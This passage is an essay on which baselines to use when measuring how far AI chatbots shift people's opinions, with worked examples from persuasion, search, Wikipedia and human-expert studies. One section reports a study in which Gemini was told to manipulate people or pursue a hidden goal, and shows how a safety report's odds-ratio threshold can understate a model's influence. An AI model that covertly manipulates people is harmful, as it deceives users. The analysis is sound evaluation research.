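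Later researchers proposed other explanations. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, explore a metacognitive one, about how people regard their own thoughts. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suggest that people silently restate their attitude while they think, and that repeating an attitude makes it more extreme. They had no direct evidence of this silent repetition, and an earlier study by Powell and Fazio had found no effect of repeating an attitude. But if repetition does make attitudes more extreme, asking people to rate a view several times could too. Participants in both arms should therefore answer the same questions equally often.

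Like Tesser and Cowan's questionnaire, the chats about dogs and iPhones keep people from thinking about the subject. An effect measured against these chats therefore includes any effect of thinking about the subject for nine minutes. For conspiracy theories, this could make the AI look less influential than it is. Believers start with a high level of belief, so merely thinking about the theory should raise it. If thinking raised belief by 2 points, an AI that lowered belief by 14.6 points would have an effect of −16.6 relative to thinking alone, but only −13.2 relative to an unrelated chat in which belief fell by 1.4.

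There is some evidence that this doesn't happen. Most participants in *Just the Facts* wrote down their evidence for the theory before they first rated it, but one group rated it first. That group's average rating was 82.5, compared with 80.5 in a group that wrote first. The difference could easily be due to chance, but mere thought would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

Writing down evidence may differ from just thinking, though. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) reports that mere thought made attitudes slightly more extreme, whereas analysing the reasons for them made them slightly less extreme. Telling participants to "think about this question" may therefore produce a different baseline from telling them to "list your reasons", so a study that uses either instruction should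 report the exact wording.

Thinking about an issue on their own pushes people on opposite sides of the scale further apart, so their average may not move. An adviser that kept both groups from becoming more extreme would then seem to have no effect, unless researchers analysed each side separately.

### A control that takes real effort

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguing with a chatbot could reduce political polarisation. Their 527 US participants argued either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. In the main group, 469 people argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, while the other 58 wrote an essay alone as the control. The essays were nearly as demanding as the conversations, with mental load averaging 6.41 for the essays and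 7.02 for the chatbot on a 1–9 scale. The researchers warn against treating the essays as a trivial placebo.

The table shows how the chatbot groups differed from the essay groups, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Arguing for one's own view | Arguing against one's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the opposing position | 0.43 more | No significant difference |
| Reduction in the gap between ratings of one's own side and the other side | 0.33 more (borderline significance) | No significant difference |
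| Understanding of the other side's perspective | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |

These results make sense given what each essay writer had to do. Someone who writes in support of their own view goes over familiar arguments, while the chatbot presents opposing ones. Someone who writes against their own view has to come up with the opposing arguments themselves, while the chatbot defends what they already believe. In this second case, with a control group that did nothing, the researchers could have credited the chatbot with benefits that people can get from writing an essay.

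The evidence for that second case is weak, however, because only 58 people wrote essays, divided between two tasks. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the control group's average shift is about 5 points with 58 people. It is about 1 point with 1,400 people, roughly the size of the control group in the second study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also point out that people write essays alone, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of talking with an AI from the effect of having any conversation. They suggest adding a group in which people talk to each other.

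### Counting everything, including what people learn

A comparison with no assistance is most valuable when nearly everyone uses an adviser. Suppose that half the public uses one adviser and half uses another, and that each raises people's rating of how wrong it is to eat meat by 3 points. Comparing the advisers with each other would show no effect, but comparing either with no assistance would show the 3-point change in public opinion. The no-assistance baseline is also fairly stable, because a control chat about cats should have much the same effect on people's views on meat from year to year, while rival advisers and search engines keep changing.

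Widespread use also makes an adviser's accumulated influence hard to measure. If Ruth has discussed meat with an adviser every month for a year, her starting rating already reflects those conversations, and so do the ratings of people like her in the control group. The experiment estimates the effect of one more conversation, which may be close to zero even if the first twelve changed her view a lot. Measuring the accumulated influence would require a randomly chosen group to go without AI for months, and some of them would probably use it anyway.

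As the example of Ruth's mistake about hens showed, this baseline also counts what people learn as influence, so a good teacher can get the worst score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a model instructed to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Across their instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

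In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI was instructed to inform people rather than persuade them, and by 10.9 points when it was instructed to persuade them with evidence. Belief fell by only 3.8 points in the arm without evidence or reasoning, where the AI relied far more on stories and metaphors. A regulator who treated the smallest effect as the safest would choose the adviser that gave people the least evidence and reasoning.

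A large effect doesn't necessarily reflect good teaching, though. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A 2-point shift counts the same whether a true or a false claim caused it, so researchers still need to check the direction of the effect separately.

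### When to use it

A no-assistance baseline suits decisions like the broadcaster's, about whether an adviser affects views at all. It also suits estimates of how far a widely used adviser shifts a population's views.

Which no-assistance baseline to use depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. If Ruth asks for a stew recipe and the adviser remarks on how farmers treat cattle, she would not otherwise have thought about the subject, so an unrelated chat is the better control. If she has set aside an evening to make up her mind about it, the fair comparison is with thinking alone. Her own earlier answer is a sufficient baseline only when her view shifts far more than drift could explain.

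A study that can include two control groups should use both an unrelated chat and thinking alone, since the first controls for contact with a chatbot and the second for the effect of thinking about the question. Another option is a chatbot that asks people to explain their views on the question but offers no information or opinions. In the example with the 10-point shift, comparing the adviser with this chatbot would subtract the effects of both thinking and contact with a chatbot, leaving the 5 points that come from what the adviser says. The researcher would have to write the questions carefully, because a leading question can also change someone's mind.

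## Comparing with web search or reading material

If Ruth would have looked her question up anyway, only the difference between consulting the adviser and looking it up belongs to the adviser. Suppose, as before, that she would reach 44 on her own and 50 with the adviser, and that fifteen minutes with a search engine would take her to 48. The adviser's effect is 6 points compared with no assistance but only 2 compared with search:

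adviser − no assistance = (adviser − search) + (search − no assistance)

6 = 2 + 4

The 4-point shift comes from looking into the question, whatever source people use. A library that already has a search engine on its computers can ignore it, because its visitors' views would shift that far with or without the adviser. The same reasoning applies to an encyclopedia article or a leaflet, if that is what people would otherwise read.

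This comparison only works for people who would otherwise have looked for the information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. Only 29% named internet search as a way they had followed politics in that time, compared with 54% for television. Some of the chatbot users might have searched instead, but others might have watched the news or not pursued the question.

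If 60% of people like Ruth would have searched and 40% would have done nothing, their average view without the adviser would be 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 44, or 46.4. The adviser's effect would be 3.6 points, which lies between the results of the two simple comparisons. A researcher can estimate this mixture by asking people, before the draw, what they would normally do, or by letting the control arm do whatever they like and recording what they choose.

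### Researching politics with a chatbot or a search engine

Luettgau and his co-authors, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran a trial that contains both comparisons. They had 1,147 UK residents rate statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each person then researched two of the four topics, drawn at random, and rated the statements on all four again. The researchers randomly assigned 584 people to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) for their research and 563 to use an internet search engine.

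Each person's views on the two topics they did not research serve as a no-assistance baseline, much like the unrelated chats in persuasion experiments, because the person spent the session using the same tool on something else. This assumes that reading about one topic, such as immigration, does not change anyone's views on another, such as prisons. The search arm is the other baseline.

Each topic had sixteen factual statements, half of them true, and ten statements of political opinion, half progressive and half conservative. One opinion was that prisons should rehabilitate offenders, not punish them. Another, about the closest in the trial to a moral question like Ruth's, was that treating perpetrators fairly matters at least as much as justice for victims.

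The table gives the main estimates, each with the interval that contains the true value with 95% probability under the researchers' statistical model:

| Outcome | Researched topics compared with topics not researched | AI compared with search |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true over false statements | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Agreement with progressive over conservative statements | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
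| Agreement with distrustful over trusting statements | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

The 0.23 is in log-odds and combines a rise in agreement with progressive statements and a fall in agreement with conservative ones. If the movement was split evenly between them, someone with a 50% chance of rating a progressive statement above a certain point on the scale would have about a 53% chance after researching the topic. The shift is small, but its interval is well above zero.

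There is a political shift compared with topics that people didn't research, but no sign of one compared with search. A broadcaster deciding whether to warn its audience that a chatbot may affect their opinions should use the first comparison, and would find a shift to warn about. The library should use the comparison with search, which gives it no reason to treat the adviser differently from the search engine.

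Neither comparison explains why research moved people in a progressive direction. The facts may favour progressive positions on these topics, so people who learn more tend to adopt them. Or the web may lean progressive, and chatbots may have picked up the same lean from web text in their training data. In that case, comparing a chatbot with search cancels out the lean they share, and a strongly slanted adviser could show an estimated effect of zero.

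### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

The paper's title claims equivalence, that AI works "as effectively as" search. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any value between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. They found that the interval for the difference in knowledge contained this entire range, and took this as further evidence of no difference.

By contrast, the rule for margins given earlier requires the whole interval to lie inside the zone. The intervals for political views (−0.12 to 0.16) and for knowledge extend well beyond the zone on both sides, so both results are undecided.

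The direction matters because, if enclosing the zone counted as evidence of equivalence, researchers could strengthen their case by recruiting fewer people. A trial with 20 participants might produce an interval from −1 to 1, which would also enclose the zone.

The trial's best estimate is that the two tools are nearly equal, but the interval includes differences large enough to matter in practice. If the average political shift across the two arms is 0.23, as estimated, the shift at the upper end of the interval would be 0.31 with AI and 0.15 with search, so the chatbots would be moving people about twice as far. At the lower end, it would be 0.17 with AI and 0.29 with search.

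The simple averages for knowledge also differ more between AI and search than the model's estimate suggests. On the researchers' chart, belief in true statements rises by 0.13 points with AI and 0.08 with search, while belief in false statements falls by 0.18 with AI and 0.10 with search. Any real difference would therefore favour the chatbots. The model's estimate may be so close to zero because it also accounts for changes on the topics people did not research.

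Luettgau and his co-authors' second argument is that adding terms for the difference between AI and search did not improve their models' predictions. This shows that the data can be described well without assuming a difference. But a difference of 0.1 would hardly improve predictions of how individuals rate individual statements, so the test has little power to detect the kind of difference at issue.

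A margin of 0.05 was narrow for a trial of this size, and the researchers report that they did not formally calculate the sample size they needed. Even if the true difference were zero, the trial would have needed about eight times as many people for the interval to fit inside the zone. With a margin of 0.2, the same data would have established equivalence for both knowledge and political views. That margin might be reasonable for the library if the library had chosen it before seeing the results.

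A further trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to persuade or to flatter. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in how much people's belief in true over false statements changed (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12), and concluded that such instructions did not change views more than ordinary chatbots do. This outcome is a poor test of that conclusion. The persuasive version argued for a side drawn at random, and the flattering version supported whatever people already believed, so movements in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and others avoid this problem by measuring movement towards the side the model was arguing for.

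### Wikipedia as the standard

When the control is a fixed text, a researcher knows exactly what everyone in the control group read. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia as this kind of control. Its 1,912 US participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded that universities teach the histories of minority groups.

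The researchers randomly assigned each person a summary taken from Wikipedia or one of three kinds written by GPT-4o. They told the model only to act as a historian and teacher for the default summaries, and gave it liberal or conservative opinions to adopt for the other two kinds. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

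| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The second is 0.21 rather than 0.20 because of rounding. The default summaries moved readers about half as far as those with a deliberate liberal framing, although nobody had asked the model to persuade. A difference of 0.10 would be 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the study, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if someone often uses chatbots for factual information. The experiment did not test this, since each person read only two summaries.

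The result for the default summaries is also less certain than the result for the liberal ones. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group, while the liberal summaries had an effect of about 0.2 in all three.

These numbers measure GPT-4o's influence only if the Wikipedia articles don't change readers' opinions. The experiment can't confirm this because it has no group that read nothing. The table below shows what the two averages would mean under different assumptions about the opinions people would have expressed without reading either text.

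| Average opinion with no text (assumed) | Effect of Wikipedia | Effect of default GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 3.37 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 3.47 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 3.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3.57 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the last row, GPT-4o has no effect, and Wikipedia moves its readers in a conservative direction. In the first row, both texts move readers in a liberal direction, and the comparison shows only half of GPT-4o's effect. Some evidence suggests that the model contributes to the gap. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests, even when they removed the instruction to act as a historian. However, this finding does not show how far the model's writing moves readers.

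"Neutral" could also mean that a text gives each side fair weight, or that it went through a fair process. Karell points out that Wikipedia's editing is transparent while chatbot development is opaque. Readers who suspect an article of slant can look up who changed what and how other editors responded. Critics can therefore examine the baseline itself, which is a good reason to prefer Wikipedia as a reference text. But a transparent or balanced text may still change the views of readers who didn't already know the facts.

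Some decisions don't require a neutral baseline. If a school's pupils now read Wikipedia and the school is thinking of giving them GPT-4o instead, it needs to know the difference of 0.10, whichever text causes it. The school would need a neutral baseline only to say that one of the two was biased.

The result may be compatible with the trial in which chatbots and search produced the same political shift, because people who search choose their own pages, which may frame an issue more like GPT-4o than like Wikipedia. The experiments also differed in country, subject and format. The American participants read a finished summary and could not ask questions. An adviser can differ from an encyclopedia without differing from the web as a whole, so "compared with what people would read" is still too vague to define an estimand.

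### One-sided cards

In the Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues used a reading control that was not meant to be neutral. About a third of the 10,101 participants turned over six information cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given either instructions to manipulate them (the manipulative chatbot) or only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive people or invent misinformation (the hidden-goal chatbot).

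The researchers chose the direction of persuasion at random and selected the cards to fit it. On public policy, all six cards argued for the same side. On investments, three cards praised the assigned fund and three criticised its rival. On health, three cards were favourable reviews of one food supplement and three were unfavourable reviews of the other. The supplements, funds and reviews were all fictitious.

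Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Among those who started on the assigned side or exactly in the middle, the researchers counted how many strengthened their belief, meaning it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Among those who started on the other side, they counted how many flipped to the assigned side. Participants then had chances to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The percentages below come from the published counts.

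| Outcome | Manipulative chatbot | Hidden-goal chatbot | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investments: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investments: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investments: asked for advice | 20% | 19% | 17% |
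| Investments: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for advice | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, both chatbots changed more beliefs and gained more signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not significant. On investments, both had large effects on belief and led more people to invest their bonus. On health, the only significant differences were that the manipulative chatbot reversed more people's beliefs than the cards did and the hidden-goal chatbot strengthened fewer people's beliefs.

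The study also found that people in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most outcomes. On policy and health, for instance, people in India committed to action more often, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the chatbot and card arms for this analysis, so it shows how readily people in each country changed their beliefs or acted, but not how much more the chatbot influenced them than the cards did.

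### What the odds ratios depend on

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who didn't. With the manipulative chatbot, 316 people strengthened their belief about the investments and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. As percentages, 49% strengthened their belief with the chatbot and 17% with the cards, so people were about 2.9 times as likely to do so with the chatbot, not 4.76 times.

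On health, the manipulative chatbot's odds ratio for the same outcome is only 1.04, even though it strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people, compared with 49% on investments. The gap between the odds ratios comes entirely from the controls, since the health cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of their readers and the investment cards only 17%.

The odds ratios depend heavily on how well the control cards worked. If the investment cards had worked as well as the health cards, the investment odds ratio would have been 0.71 instead of 4.76, and the chatbot would have appeared weaker than the cards. If the health cards had worked only as well as the investment cards, the health odds ratio would have been 7.0 instead of 1.04. These figures don't predict what either experiment would have found, because choosing a supplement differs from dividing up an investment. But readers can't use the odds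 ratios to rank the three domains by how persuasive the chatbot was in each.

The company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health topics, but does not mention that this result is relative to the cards. The paper discusses two possible causes, the strength of the health cards and Gemini's built-in safeguards on health, which may have made the conversations stilted. Participants' ratings fit the second explanation. On a five-point scale, they gave the hidden-goal chatbot an average of 2.7 for helpfulness on health, against 3.9 on investments and 4.3 on policy. The explanations may both be right, since the safeguards could have made the chatbot weak and the persuasive reviews could have made the control strong.

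Balanced cards, with arguments for both sides, would probably have moved fewer people towards the assigned side, and having no cards would probably have moved fewer still. The table below assumes rates for those two controls and keeps the chatbots' results on health unchanged.

| Control | Beliefs strengthened in the control arm | Odds ratio, manipulative chatbot | Odds ratio, hidden-goal chatbot |
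|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided cards, as used | 58% | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Balanced cards | 35% (assumed) | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| No cards | 15% (assumed) | 8.1 | 5.7 |

Exactly half of the people who talked to the hidden-goal chatbot strengthened their belief, so the finding that it strengthened beliefs less than the control did would disappear under any control in which fewer than half did. The assumed rates could be wrong, because people sometimes take from balanced material only the arguments they already like, and thinking about a topic can make their views more extreme even if they read nothing. Only an experiment with these controls could show how large the odds ratios would be.

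Comparing a chatbot with the one-sided cards is still useful for estimating how much someone who wants to manipulate the public would gain by using a chatbot instead of the printed leaflets already available to them.

### From odds ratio to safety report

Google DeepMind uses this type of comparison when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that severe harm can reasonably be expected. A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

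Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an evaluation in which 421 UK participants talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards with common arguments for or against a position. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the cards on most measures. It did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Three months later, Google DeepMind's model card for the next version, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reported a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again placed the model below the threshold, without specifying the threshold.

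Successive models can be compared if each test uses the same cards and similar participants. The absolute verdict is harder to justify, because the company defines its critical level by how much a model can change people's beliefs, while an odds ratio against one-sided cards measures how much more the model changes them than the cards do. If the cards succeed 30% of the time, a chatbot with an odds ratio of 3.6 succeeds 61% of the time. If the cards were rewritten to succeed half the time, the odds ratio would fall to about 1.5, although the chatbot would be as persuasive as before. A threshold stated as an odds ratio therefore needs a fixed set of cards and a measurement of how far those cards move people on their own.

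The subject matter also affects the figure. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio for belief change was 2.1 on policy and 4.8 on investments. A company that tested only policy topics could miss the domain where its model differs most from the control.

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same weakness as the comparison of AI with search, because finding no significant difference between two models doesn't show that they are equally manipulative.

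### Setting up the search or the text

To measure the effect of switching from search to an AI adviser, a researcher should let the control arm search freely, because choosing what to read is part of searching. But this baseline isn't constant, because search results vary by country and by month, and search engines now often answer questions with AI. If the control arm reads a fixed text instead, other researchers can inspect it and repeat the experiment years later, but the result depends on who wrote the text. One compromise is to save a set of search results from a single day, along with the pages they link to, and let people choose freely among those.

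Time raises a similar problem. Participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues stopped when they were ready, taking an average of 17.9 minutes to research two topics with AI and 19.8 minutes with search. Letting people stop when they are ready is right for the library, because people would also finish sooner with a faster tool in real life. A researcher who wants to compare the tools' effects per minute has to fix the time, though doing so would have made little difference in this trial. If the shift grew steadily with time, two more minutes with the chatbot would have increased the shift of about 0.24 by about 10%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

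The imbalance is probably greater in the manipulation study. Six cards of a sentence or two each take a minute or two to read, while five exchanges with a chatbot take longer and require people to write replies. Part of the chatbot's advantage may come from this extra time and effort. Having people read a longer text or respond to each card in writing would reduce the difference.

To interpret the baseline, the researcher can log the queries, pages and time on each page for people in the search arm, then check whether they searched, whether they also used a chatbot, and which way their sources leaned. If Ruth's counterparts mostly landed on the websites of animal charities, "compared with search" means something close to "compared with animal charities". As with transcripts, the researcher should not compare people according to the pages they chose. Browsing records on moral and political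 questions are sensitive, so participants need to know in advance what the researcher will keep.

The slant of a fixed text can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a charity's leaflet against eating meat would take Ruth to 56 and a balanced article would take her to 47, while the adviser takes her to 50. The adviser's effect is −6 compared with the leaflet, so it seems to make her more comfortable with eating meat, but +3 compared with the article, so it seems to make her less comfortable. When people consult an adviser to make up their own minds, a balanced article is usually the fairer control. A one-sided text is better when the adviser itself argues for a side, or when people would otherwise see one-sided material.

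A smaller arm that reads something irrelevant is worth adding, whichever text the researcher chooses. The difference between that arm and the readers of the text measures how much the text alone changes people's views. Such an arm would have shown directly how persuasive the health reviews in the manipulation study were, and which row of the table of assumptions was closest to the truth for the Wikipedia experiment.

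## Comparing with a human expert

Some people take hard questions to another person rather than a search engine. A patient deciding whether to stop treatment might talk to a doctor or the hospital's ethicist, and a pupil might ask a teacher whether it is wrong to eat meat. These conversations change people's views, and society mostly accepts that. If an AI adviser has no more influence than a doctor, teacher or counsellor, it is hard to object to its influence on the basis of size alone. Suppose a fifteen-minute conversation with an ethicist would move Ruth to 49. The adviser moves her to 50, so its effect is 1 point compared with the ethicist and 6 points compared with thinking alone.

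But society's acceptance of an expert's influence depends on more than its size. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, point out that society trusts clinicians with value judgements because professional ethics bind them, and that algorithms offer no similar basis for trust. Some experts also have legal duties. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, describe EU rules that require firms giving personal investment advice to act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts of interest and check that a product suits the client. If the developer of Ruth's adviser owes her no such duties, showing that the adviser influences her as much as an ethicist would is not enough to justify treating the two alike.

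### Advising and persuading

A doctor advising a patient tries to help them decide well and may leave the choice open, while a debater or fundraiser tries to move people to a position fixed in advance. Most experiments that compare AI with human experts use persuaders like these, because success is easy to measure when the expert is assigned a side.

Whether the human expert is trying to persuade or to advise affects the result, just as it matters whether a reading control is a one-sided leaflet or a balanced article. A fair comparison gives the AI and the human the same task. It compares an AI system instructed to persuade with a human persuader, and an ordinary chatbot with someone Ruth would go to for advice.

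*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI persuaders with human ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a persuader who argued for it. The persuader was either a leading AI model or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

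The human persuaders came from several groups:

- 132 random laypeople, recruited online
- 87 selected laypeople, who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy positions and did about eight hours of paid research on them
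- 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have said in their place

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with an unrelated chat | AI's effect compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

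Adding the two figures in a row gives the AI's effect compared with an unrelated chat. The sum is 12.9 points in the rows for random laypeople and elite debaters, and between 12.8 and 13.8 in the others. The AI was about equally persuasive throughout, yet a report could truthfully put its effect at 12.9, 8.2 or 4.6 points, depending on the baseline. A campaign gains 12.9 points from using the AI if it would otherwise not have contacted these voters, 8.2 if the AI replaces untrained volunteers, and 4.6 if it replaces champion debaters.

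In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would be about 11 times as effective as the canvassers at the lower end of that interval and 2.3 times as effective at the upper end.

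The comparison also changes with time. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Shifts in moral views may not fade in the same way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the shifts were larger after two weeks than straight after the conversation, although only 53 people took part and none talked to a human.

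None of these results shows how the AI would compare with an ethicist who was not trying to win. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to people whom an audience already knows and trusts, so it may not hold against Ruth's own doctor.

### Whether to equalise speed and volume

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers held one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That difference would count as negligible with a margin of 2 points and as undecided with a margin of 1.

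The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how many claims it makes, whether or not they are true.

The researchers matched the length of each message, but not of the whole conversation. The limited AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' 4.7, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters 280. The debaters were slower partly because the software stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply and, to keep out AI-written text, from pasting anything in. If they could have pasted prepared paragraphs, they might have been faster and more persuasive.

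Whether to equalise the speed and volume of the AI adviser and the human expert depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A hospital that offers an AI adviser will offer it at full speed, and patients will read everything it writes, so volume is part of the influence the hospital needs to measure. A test that slowed the adviser down would measure a product no patient will use. Equalising makes sense for someone who wants to know whether AI arguments are more persuasive word for word, or whether capping message length would make chatbots less influential.

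Researchers can answer both questions by testing the AI at full speed and at human speed. Here the two versions differed by 4.2 points, the combined effect of speed and volume. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more versions, one that writes long messages slowly and one that writes short messages fast.

In an earlier experiment in Hebrew, Havin and Kleinman (2025, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*) had people discuss five policy questions, such as a tax on fatty food, with either another participant or a chatbot that kept its messages short and imitated the user's style. People changed their yes-or-no answers to 19.2% of the questions after talking to the chatbot and 23.6% after talking to a person. The difference was not significant, but with only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The human partners were peers with no instructions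 to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

Comparing single conversations ignores how often people have them. *Meet your new medical ethicist*, by the medical ethicist Sokol (2025), lists constant availability and infinite patience among ChatGPT's advantages as an ethics adviser. Ruth might get one half-hour appointment with an ethicist but consult a chatbot on ten evenings. To measure the effect of offering each, a hospital should give one group an appointment and another a month's access to the chatbot, then compare the groups' views at the end of the month.

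### The source and the text

A human expert differs from an AI adviser in what they say and in who they are. To isolate the second difference, a researcher can give everyone the same text and change only its stated source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told a third that an expert AI model had written it, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

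In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The shift was smaller with the AI label than with the human label, by an estimated difference of −1.04 points with an interval from −2.89 to 0.80. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of 3 points, which the interval narrowly excludes, but a difference of 2 points remains possible. When the researchers left out people who disbelieved the label, the estimated difference grew to −1.82 points, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

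The two labels were probably about equally persuasive, and any penalty for being an AI is probably small compared with the effect of the text. The AI's lead over debaters therefore probably didn't depend on hiding its identity. But the experiment compared two anonymous authors on policies about which few people hold strong views, so it cannot show how much Ruth's years of trust in a particular doctor add to the influence of what the doctor says.

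### When one answer is plainly better

Greubel and colleagues, at the University of Bayreuth, tested advisers on an investment task that, unlike a political question, has a correct answer. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of play money to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index:

- Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value.
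- Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

The final value is proportional to (amount − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee). For someone who invests 45 units, this is 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, so A is better however the index performs. For someone who invests 100, it is 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better. B becomes the better choice above about 67 units.

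Some participants chose a fund alone, while others first talked to a chatbot or a human adviser. The adviser promoted either the better or the worse fund, chosen at random, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the participant chose the fund they were promoting. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the better fund.

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
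|---|---|---|
| Lay adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2 | 34.4 |

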